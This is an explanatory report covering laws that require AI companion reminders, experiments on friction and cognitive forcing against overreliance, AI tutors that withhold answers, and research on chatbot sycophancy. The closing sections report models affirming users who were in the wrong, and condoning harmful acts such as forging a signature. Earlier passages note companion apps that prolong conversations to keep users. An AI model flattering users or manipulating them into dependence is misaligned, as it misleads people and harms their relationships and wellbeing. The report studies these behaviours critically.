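Earlier drafts went further. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 243* analyses a version that would have sent the "not human" reminder to everybody. That version would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The final law dropped this requirement, so it interrupts young users at intervals but does less about the features that keep them using the chatbot. In September 2026 Newsom signed a further law, SB 1119, which OpenAI supported. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that it will impose time limits for minors and require operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

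New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires operators of AI companions to tell users of every age that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do so at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The rule doesn't require anyone to suggest a break.

New York has since added much stricter rules for minors. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law, effective 1 January 2027, that prohibits a dozen "unsafe" companion features for users under 18, including pretending to be human. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. According to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, the state's attorney general can sue developers, and the penalties could include shutting a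 chatbot down. Policy analyst Justine Gluck told LaCasse that the categories are so broad that it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Reminders, by contrast, are easy for regulators to check, which may be one reason legislators like them.

China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that simulate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, educational tools and question-answering services that don't involve such interaction. Article 18 requires two separate reminders, according to the full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Providers must remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. When providers notice signs of excessive dependence or addiction, they must also remind the user, by a pop-up or something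 equally prominent, that an AI is producing the replies. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the two-hour reminder as required only for users who show signs of dependence, but the translation has no such limit.

China also regulates more of what happens between reminders. Providers may not please users so excessively that they cause emotional dependence and damage users' real relationships, and they may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. They must let users leave easily and may not prolong the conversation to keep them, as some companion apps do when a user says goodbye. Fines are low, at 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000), but if a provider refuses to comply, the authorities can order it to stop offering the service.

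One sec interrupts people as they decide whether to open an app, whereas the laws mostly require a reminder only after two or three hours. By then a user has had plenty of time to become absorbed, and someone who talks to a companion for an hour every evening would never see that reminder. New York's daily notice at the start is better timed, but it gives users no reason to stop.

### Could "this is not a human" do harm?

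The New York rule is based on an argument about attachment. Assemblymember Alex Bores told Gothamist, in *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, that people who know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it as if it were human. He thinks a reminder interrupts the process of developing feelings for it. Pointing out that users already know the chatbot is an AI therefore doesn't rebut his argument.

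The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her co-author Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot protects them. They published their argument in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, and UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises it. Many people deliberately seek out a chatbot to talk to, so a reminder tells them nothing new and probably won't reduce their risk by much. It may also increase distress in people who are already isolated, because it reminds them that they have no person to talk to. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts if designers take care over their wording and timing.

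Their paper is an opinion piece, and nobody seems to have tested its prediction directly in distressed users of companion apps. The study that Zohar and colleagues cite offers some indirect support, because people rated empathetic replies lower once they knew an AI had written them. But those people had just learned this, whereas a reminder tells companion app users something they have already been told. If repeated reminders do make users feel less heard, Bores and Laestadius could both be right, because the loss of comfort might weaken an unhealthy attachment in a teenager who has friends to turn to but leave a housebound adult lonelier.

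A trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning users to a reminder to take a break, a reminder that the companion is an AI, both or neither. It would need to measure distress and contact with other people, as well as time in the app. California combines the two messages for minors, so researchers can't tell from its law alone which of them helps or hurts. China's rules separate them but direct the AI reminder at people who seem dependent, the group for whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's warning is most worrying. The same rules require providers to respond to extreme emotion with calming words and encouragement to seek help, so a provider may have to comfort a user and remind them that they are talking to a machine around the same time.

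## Does an extra step make people use AI answers better?

Designers use lockouts and break reminders to get people to stop, but someone who asks Claude whether two medicines are safe together needs a correct answer. An extra step helps them only if it makes them more likely to end up with one. A step that makes people more suspicious can lead them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones, so a good study has to measure both effects.

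Expertise doesn't prevent overreliance. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians relied on a language model in their diagnoses even when it was wrong. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help either. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve.

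The three researchers borrowed a technique from medicine called cognitive forcing. Some doctors work through a checklist, pause deliberately, or make themselves rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis.

### An experiment with meals

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice, and the researchers made it wrong about the ingredient a quarter of the time. Each participant used two set-ups. Some set-ups showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one had no AI. In the three forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing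 the image.

When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% with forcing. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But people without AI got the same questions right 49% of the time, so forcing reversed a little under half of the drop in accuracy that the bad advice caused.

Across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. These averages imply that when the AI was correct, forcing lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to about 67%. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also note that the forcing designs reduced reliance on the AI's correct suggestions as well as its wrong ones. The AI was right about 75% of the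 time, so participants would have done better by always following it.

The study is also known for finding that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The evidence for this is mainly a correlation, in that people dealt best with the AI's mistakes in the set-ups they trusted and liked least. People did rate the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they were not significantly less trusting of them or less willing to use them, and no forcing design clearly outperformed the others. Irritation at a useful obstacle could explain the correlation, but people who caught the AI making mistakes also had good reason to trust it less.

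Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing helped some people more than others, splitting participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% among those who enjoy it more and from 50% to 37% among the rest, though the second drop was not statistically significant. The researchers worried that forcing might widen the gap between the two groups, but their results don't clearly show this. Both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), though they differed more on the harder task of also choosing the best replacement. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in need for cognition when an AI helped them judge loan applications, but that study tested explanations, not forcing.

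### A second click

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, made a language model's answers harder to reach only where they thought a person didn't need help. They had 100 people answer 60 multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy, elementary mathematics, and high-school computer science and biology. Participants first took a quiz with five questions on each topic. During the main task, they could click to see which answer the model would pick. In the friction group, anyone who had outscored the model on a topic had to click a second time to see its answers on that topic. A message next to the second button showed how many questions out of ten the model usually got right and how many the participant would probably get right.

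People in the friction group looked at the model's answers less often, and their accuracy hardly changed. This is only indirect evidence about overreliance, because people who look less often may miss good advice as well as bad, and the researchers didn't record what people would have answered before looking. Participants also asked for less help in biology, where nobody faced a second click. They may have concluded that the model was weak in general, or become more confident in themselves. The click came with a comparison of scores, so the study can't show which one changed people's behaviour. The rule for adding friction is also dated, because few people would now outscore an assistant on school mathematics and the second button would rarely appear.

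### Later experiments disagree

There appears to be no meta-analysis of experiments on cognitive forcing, and recent papers conflict. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists forcing among the methods with a positive effect, but cites only one study for this. In an experiment reported in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* mentions work in which forcing made people defer to the machine even more. It also points to alert fatigue among physicians, who may stop paying attention to warnings when they see too many.

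In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on longer pieces of work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or finding the main themes in product reviews. For each task, people saw a plan and a draft that an AI had written from it. The researchers had planted a mistake in three of the five plans, and it carried over into the draft. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in one of its steps. A second group had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

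People who considered the AI's assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who considered what would happen if a step changed accepted the most. This was the only significant difference in overreliance. According to the abstract, asking about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but it was not significantly more effective than asking nothing. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, is inconclusive. It reversed the ranking of the designs, but it also reversed which tasks people found harder, so its scores may be reversed.

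Participants in the same study rated the what-if question as more helpful, although it did worse. If people can't tell which kind of friction helps them, a company that picks designs by user ratings may choose the wrong one.

Withholding part of an explanation has had limited success. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. An AI suggested solutions with a full explanation, a partial one that left people something to work out, or no explanation. People relied on wrong suggestions less with a partial explanation than with none, and least with a full one.

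Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest why a full explanation might work better. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. Their five studies had 731 participants, and according to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. A designer who wants people to check answers might therefore do better to make checking easier than to make the answer harder to reach. For example, an assistant could put a claim about a contract next to the sentence that supports it.

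*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true and could ask for advice in one of eight styles. Accuracy improved most with advice that walked people through the reasoning step by step and advice that stated the key evidence directly. Socratic questions, which asked people what evidence was missing, did not improve accuracy as much. Participants' favourite style, which gave plausible but loosely related context, was not the one that helped most. The researchers tested each style on only five claims, so some of the differences between styles may come from the claims.

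### Six ways to slow a chatbot

Chen and Gero's study compares more kinds of friction than the others, with two designs for each of its three mechanisms. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight texts of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power and universal basic income. They wrote one with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot (the "ChatGPT" condition) and one alone. They then gave an interview, did 50 simple sums to clear their short-term memory, and tried to write down what they remembered of their texts.

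With ordinary ChatGPT, people took 3.15 minutes per text on average. They rated their sense of ownership at 2.00 out of 5 and scored 0.38 on recall, where 1 means remembering everything. The table shows how much each alternative added. Workload is the average of five ratings, including mental demand, effort and frustration.

| Design | Mechanism | What it did | Workload | Minutes | Ownership | Recall |
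|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Contribution | Required a prompt of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many words as the user wrote | +5.73 | +3.41 | +1.92 | +0.23 |
| User Echo | Contribution | Required a tentative answer before the model replied | +2.13 | +2.0 to +2.3 | +1.04 | +0.07 |
| Hold Reveal | Access | Blurred the reply unless the user held down four keys | +4.55 | +2.0 to +2.3 | +1.00 | +0.23 |
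| Timer Lockout | Access | Showed the reply for 15 seconds at a time | +5.65 | +2.0 to +2.3 | +1.21 | +0.29 |
| Less is More | Output | Replied with one sentence | +4.56 | +2.0 to +2.3 | +1.38 | +0.21 |
| Elenchus | Output | Replied only with Socratic questions | +5.59 | +2.96 | +2.25 | +0.40 |
| Writing alone | None | No chatbot | +3.44 | +1.33 | +2.71 | +0.50 |

All the differences are statistically significant except User Echo's gain in recall. Elenchus roughly doubled recall, from 0.38 to 0.78, but people who wrote alone scored 0.88. Writing alone also gave people a stronger sense of ownership than any of the six designs. It took about four and a half minutes, compared with five to six and a half for the designs. Only User Echo felt like less work than writing alone.

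Chen and Gero deliberately chose topics that people could write about without looking anything up, so the chatbot had little to offer. These figures therefore don't show that people who want to remember their own text should always write without one. Someone who has to explain how a heat pump works and doesn't know can't get far without help.

With 24 people, the study can show large differences from ChatGPT, but it can't reliably rank the designs against one another. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in recall runs from 0.24 to 0.56 for Elenchus and from 0.11 to 0.48 for Timer Lockout, so the two may be equally good. People used each design once, for a few minutes, which is too short to show whether they would get used to it, find ways around it or give up on it. The memory test came at the end of the same session, so it doesn't show what they would remember a week later. The researchers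 also didn't measure whether the texts were accurate or well argued. Their results show that friction kept people more involved in the writing, but not that it helped them make better use of what the chatbot told them.

### Effort on the task and effort on the interface

The interviews help explain why similar amounts of effort felt so different. One participant found Elenchus "pretty helpful" because its questions suggested what to think about. The same participant said that when Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal hid the text again, they were busy coping with the loss of information instead of developing their ideas. Another participant couldn't scroll properly while holding down Hold Reveal's keys.

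Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, using terms from the psychology of learning. Extraneous load takes up attention without helping with the task, as a cluttered screen does, while germane load is the effort of understanding the material. They propose having several AI systems disagree openly so that the user has to decide between them. The user's effort would then go into weighing the arguments rather than operating the interface. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't test the proposal on users.

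The distinction is useful, but a designer can't always tell in advance which side of it a feature will fall on. Think Multiplier has users write about the task, which seems like effort well spent, and one participant said it made them think a lot. Another complained of writing "things for the sake of writing things", and the feature produced the largest rise in frustration of the six. Some people met the length requirement without doing the thinking. The software rejected prompts that repeated the same sentence, so one participant padded requests with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text from the chatbot's earlier replies. Any rule that counts words is open to this, because software can measure the length of a prompt much more easily than the thought behind it.

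Other participants changed how they worked in ways that may have helped them. With Less is More, one participant asked for a thesis statement, then a first claim, then an explanation, evidence and examples. People sent it about six messages per text, compared with about two for ordinary ChatGPT. They had to decide what to ask for next and how to fit the pieces together, even if they were trying to recover a full answer one sentence at a time. Only Less is More and Elenchus improved on ChatGPT in a later test of whether people could pick out a sentence they had written from three alternatives.

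Timer Lockout raised recall scores by 0.29, even though much of the effort it demanded was in using the interface. User Echo, which asked people for their own ideas, raised them by only 0.07. Chen and Gero suggest that this was because User Echo, once it had an initial answer, could still write fairly complete prose that people adopted. The lockout stopped people from copying and pasting, and one participant said of it, "I just wrote it myself." So for memory, whether people still have to compose the final text may matter more than where the obstacle is placed. The lockout was very frustrating, and a chatbot that declined to write the final paragraph might have had the same effect with less annoyance.

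The timing of the extra step also matters. One participant already knew what they wanted to argue and asked Elenchus for facts to support it. More questions didn't help them, although the same questions might have helped someone who had not yet taken a position. Similarly, if a user has spent a week thinking about a job offer and asks ChatGPT how the pension works, making them write down their priorities first would repeat work they have already done.

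### When is the lost time worth it?

In Buçinca and colleagues' study, the effect of forcing people to think depended on how accurate the AI was. It raised the share of correct choices by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. Because the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the gain and loss nearly cancelled out. If the same figures held for an assistant that was wrong once in twenty answers, forcing people to think about every answer would lower their accuracy by nearly four points. The five-point loss is a rough estimate, and people might behave differently with a better assistant. Even so, when mistakes are rarer, people have to slow down for more good answers to catch each bad one.

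A 30-second wait before each of 100 answers adds up to 50 minutes. If five of the answers are wrong and the wait leads people to correct a fifth of those, they have waited 50 minutes to correct one mistake. That is worthwhile for a tenfold error in a child's dose of medicine, but not for the wrong opening hours of a museum.

Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest using the most effective forcing designs in only a small share of cases, where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. The system would have to predict when its own answer is doubtful and when the person is unlikely to check it unprompted. Several of Chen and Gero's participants wanted to control this themselves, through a chatbot that could switch between asking questions and giving direct help.

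An extra step also helps only if people put up with it. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in fields such as medicine and law to accept friction more readily, but says that consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort improves their decisions. Someone at home can switch chatbots to avoid the extra step, whereas a hospital can require its doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

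## Do learners gain when the assistant makes them do the work?

Getting a correct answer from an assistant can leave a student worse off. If Gemini solves an algebra problem for a student with an upcoming exam, the homework will be right, but the student will have to take the exam without Gemini. Studies of learning therefore have to measure how well people do later, without the assistant.

### Why harder practice can work better

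The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulty" for one that lowers a learner's performance now but improves memory or skill later. Someone learning Portuguese, for example, can reread a list of twenty words until it looks familiar, or cover the translations and try to recall them. Recalling, which psychologists call retrieval, goes badly at first. But retrieving a word makes it easier to remember next time, and the words the learner can't recall are the ones that need more work.

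Spacing works in a similar way. A learner who studies the list on Monday and again on Thursday forgets some of it in between, so the second session feels worse than it would have on Monday. But recalling a half-forgotten word strengthens the memory more than repeating a fresh one. Learners can also try to produce an answer before they see it, by guessing a translation or attempting a proof. They will often be wrong, but trying brings to mind related knowledge that they can connect to the right answer.

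Learners tend to misjudge how much they are learning because they take ease as a sign of progress. Rereading feels easy, so they expect to remember the material. An assistant can strengthen this illusion. Fan, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* that people who produce good work with fluent AI help may credit their own competence for it. They give the example of a learner who has polished a concluding paragraph with an assistant and expects to write that well anywhere, but still can't interpret the data alone.

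*The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* (Lin and Al-Hada, 2026) describes a trial in which André Barcaui had 120 undergraduates study unfamiliar material, either with unrestricted ChatGPT or by traditional methods. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the other group scored 68.5%. The ChatGPT group had spent less time studying, which may explain part of the gap. The reported statistics also imply that only about 85 of the students took the test.

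### Direct answers compared with hints

Barcaui's trial compared ChatGPT with no ChatGPT, so it can't show whether a less forthcoming chatbot would have done better. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). PsyPost reports that the students came from about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey and had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor, which the researchers had instructed to guide students with hints. Both programs ran on GPT-4.

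During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On a later test without AI, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss.

But GPT Tutor did not clearly raise exam results above those of students with no AI, according to Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. One of them, Alp Sungu, also worked on the Turkish trial. They say the reason is unclear, but suggest that students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor would not give them answers. Students given hints more than doubled their practice grades and did much better in the exam than students given direct answers, but apparently no better than those using a textbook.

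### Do people give up sooner after AI help?

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked through 12 fraction problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

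That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the AI could help weak participants reach that threshold. The second experiment screened people with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% of the final problems and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

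The evidence for worse performance is firmer than the evidence for weaker persistence, because participants got the same pay whether they solved a problem or skipped it, and some may have skipped out of annoyance at losing the tool. The test came within minutes, so nobody knows whether either effect would last until the next day.

In the second experiment, people reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly got answers from it solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, close to the control group's 77%. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have cared more. The pattern still resembles the one in Turkey, where learners who got hints did about as well as those who practiced unaided, and learners who got direct answers did worse.

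### Learning to program with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

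The largest gap was on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). The programmers without AI met more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. This is close to the Bjorks' idea, since the errors slowed people down and people probably learned from them. The gap also matters for safety, because people who can't debug will struggle to check code written by AI.

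From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the people with AI into six styles of use.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions, then gradually handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 | 65% |
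| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own style, so the table can only suggest explanations. But the slowest group learned least, which is evidence against equating slowness with learning. The two people with the highest scores got the answer first and did their thinking afterwards, which a tutor that refused to write code would have prevented.

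Working out what to ask may itself help people learn. Some participants spent several minutes composing a single query, rereading the instructions as they went, and Shen and Tamkin suggest that this may have helped them understand the task. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with coding agents, which need fewer queries. Qi and Zhao (2026), in *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency*, compared 30,000 turns of dialogue from an AI chat site and from Stack Exchange, a forum where people are expected to show what they have already tried. People mostly dropped hedging and politeness with AI and gave orders. Qi and Zhao infer that AI users may get less practice at formulating problems, but they did not measure that skill.

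### Is a tutor that withholds answers better than no tutor?

The Turkish result leaves open whether guided help can improve learning or only avoid harming it. Oreopoulos and colleagues tested this with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee, who all used the same mathematics practice software. A randomly chosen half also had an AI tutor designed to avoid giving direct answers. Students with the tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right.

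The researchers also required some students, chosen at random, to watch at least a minute of video and answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. This friction led them to attempt 4.62 more questions in the first exercise and raised the share who got three in a row right by 28.7 percentage points. But the rule alone did not clearly improve scores on a test a week later. Among students under the rule, those who also had the AI tutor scored about three points higher on the first exercise's material than those without it. That gain was only marginally significant, though it was about as large as the benefit of having practised the material at all. Extra work seems to have improved learning only when students had help in learning from their mistakes.

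In one experiment, students did worse when they had to wait for help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students prepare for an exam that rewarded good results. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor at any time, and others could use it only after reading on their own. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students with unrestricted access outscored those who had to read first by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a middling student up about eight places in a class of a hundred. Because the exam rewards gave these students a reason to learn the material, they may have needed less protection from shortcuts. Still, the result counts against assuming that people should always struggle before they get help.

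Two longer trials of AI tutors have found gains, but they are weaker evidence about friction than their headlines suggest. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in Sierra Leone, whose teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with classes taught as usual. The tutor asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%. But the control classes had no AI, so the trial can't show whether a tutor that gave answers freely would have done worse. The teachers also planned the lessons, put students in pairs and led discussions afterwards, which may have contributed to the gains. Google was testing its own product, though an outside firm wrote and ran the tests.

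*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in remedial mathematics at 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Their tutor, Khanmigo, also withheld answers and came with Khan Academy's practice exercises. Together, the tutor and exercises raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Earlier research suggests that the exercises alone would have raised scores about as much. Many students in the control classes used other practice software, so this trial doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers either.

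A trial in which students with a tutor did worse would be just as hard to interpret without knowing whether the tutor withheld answers. The result would fit the harm from GPT Base if the tutor gave answers freely, but would seriously weaken the case for guided help if it withheld them.

### Study modes, and how easily students can leave them

In 2025, OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT, Anthropic added a learning mode to Claude, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini. The ChatGPT and Claude modes respond to a problem with questions and hints, and encourage students to explain their reasoning. Guided Learning breaks a problem into steps and asks open-ended questions. All three modes are optional, so an impatient student can usually get a direct answer by turning the mode off or starting an ordinary chat.

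Many people would use AI even when asked to do the work themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers gave stricter warnings in the next pilot, and about 25% still used it. They got reliable results only after moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings. Students doing homework at home are less closely supervised than those participants and have more reason to want the answer.

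Students can also stay in the mode but barely use it. In Oreopoulos and Low's trial, 96% of the students whose messages could be analysed tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to the tutor's questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and some students typed "idk" or asked for the answer. LA School Report describes another study, by a Stanford centre, in which students averaged about two minutes a week with an AI tutor in one district and five in another, although the schools had expected an hour.

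Easier access may not be enough to change this. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default instead of requiring a click, and Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, 69% of students in the Gemini classes reached the 12 hours of use the researchers had asked for, and students focused on getting direct answers in only 5% of conversations by volume. Those students had lessons built around talking to Gemini, with a teacher in the room, whereas students in Tennessee could do the exercises and ignore Khanmigo. Such conditions are easier to set in a school than through an app.

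### Who should do the work?

Beginners have the most to lose from direct answers. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes experts who lose a skill because they stop practising from novices who never acquire it. An expert who delegates routine work can still recognise a good result, at least for a while. But "novice" should mean someone new to the task. The Next Web describes Shen and Tamkin's participants as mostly junior, although more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. They were beginners at Trio, and those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The same programmers might lose little by delegating work they already know well. Anthropic's earlier observational research, summarised by InfoQ (2026), found that AI can cut the time for such tasks by 80%.

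Withholding answers can hurt beginners most. Someone who has never seen a quadratic equation has no method to recall, and guiding questions may only confuse them. In Sierra Leone, students who started stronger in mathematics gained more. Google and Fab AI estimate that a student one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. Gaps in reading or digital skills may explain part of this difference. A sensible tutor would show a complete beginner a worked solution, then ask for one missing step, and leave out more as the learner improves.

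The right amount of friction may also depend on age. Lin and Al-Hada cite a memory experiment in which children of about 7 to 11 used outside aids too little, while those of about 12 to 15 relied on them too much. At least on that task, it would have been wrong to give the youngest children the most friction.

People who only want a task done have a good case for an assistant that simply does it. Fan and colleagues accept that handing over a one-off, low-stakes task can be a sensible use of limited attention, and object mainly when the task is supposed to build a lasting skill. An accountant who needs a script to rename 400 files once has no reason to learn Python, but a junior developer who will have to maintain the script does, even if both ask for it in the same words.

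An assistant could ask whether someone wants to learn or just needs the answer, but a student who wants to finish by ten o'clock may choose the answer. Their teacher has some right to overrule that choice, because the homework is meant as practice. An assistant has less right to overrule an adult with a deadline. It could write a developer's script now and offer a few questions about it afterwards, which would let them meet the deadline and still learn how the code works.

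## What does effortless affirmation do to users?

Someone who asks an assistant whether they were right about their sister may never find out, unlike a student who relies on easy answers and eventually sits an exam. Researchers can't check the answer either, so they look at how sure people are afterwards, whether they intend to apologise, and how they feel about the people around them. Almost all of this evidence comes from questionnaires.

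### How often do assistants take the user's side?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on three sets of messages. The first was 3,027 requests for advice. The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The third was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document. When the models took a clear position on these, they affirmed the action 47% of the time.

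The most widely quoted result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, a figure that is in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treats it as a ratio, reporting that a model is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm someone's view. The preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives the counts for the advice requests. Humans affirmed the user in 39.1% of clear-cut answers, and the models did so in 77.2% to 94.3%, with an average of 87.4%. The gap is 48 percentage points, and the models affirmed users about 2.2 times as often. A chart caption in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* also uses percentage points, placing the models 38 to 55 points above the human rate.

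The 49 is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47, the figures for the three sets of messages. If so, it is an odd average, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero only because the researchers chose posts whose authors had lost the vote, and the paper gives no human rate for the harmful statements.

These rates also leave out most of the answers. The researchers had GPT-4o label each answer to the advice requests as openly affirming, openly disapproving, implicitly affirming or neutral. They dropped the implicit and neutral answers because human annotators could not reliably tell them apart. This removed between 57% and 86% of each model's answers and more than two-thirds of the human ones. Across all answers, the models openly affirmed the user 25% of the time, compared with 12% for humans. That is still about twice as often, but the gap narrows to about 13 points.

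The assistants approved more often than these human advisers did, but the two groups differed more in how often they disapproved. The humans openly disapproved in 19% of all their answers, and the assistants did so in 3%.

The human advisers were mostly strangers on Reddit, whose top-voted comments can be harsh. One told a poster, "You're not just selfish. You're deluded." A friend would probably have been gentler, so the gap between an assistant and the people its users normally confide in may be smaller. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and they differed widely. Gemini sided with the poster 18% of the time and Qwen 79%, according to The Decoder. A company can build an assistant that affirms people much less than its rivals do.

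### What does one conversation change?

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged their side to be in the wrong. In one story, a man tells his parents at a family Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage, and the sister-in-law finds out. Participants then read a reply telling them they were either right or wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

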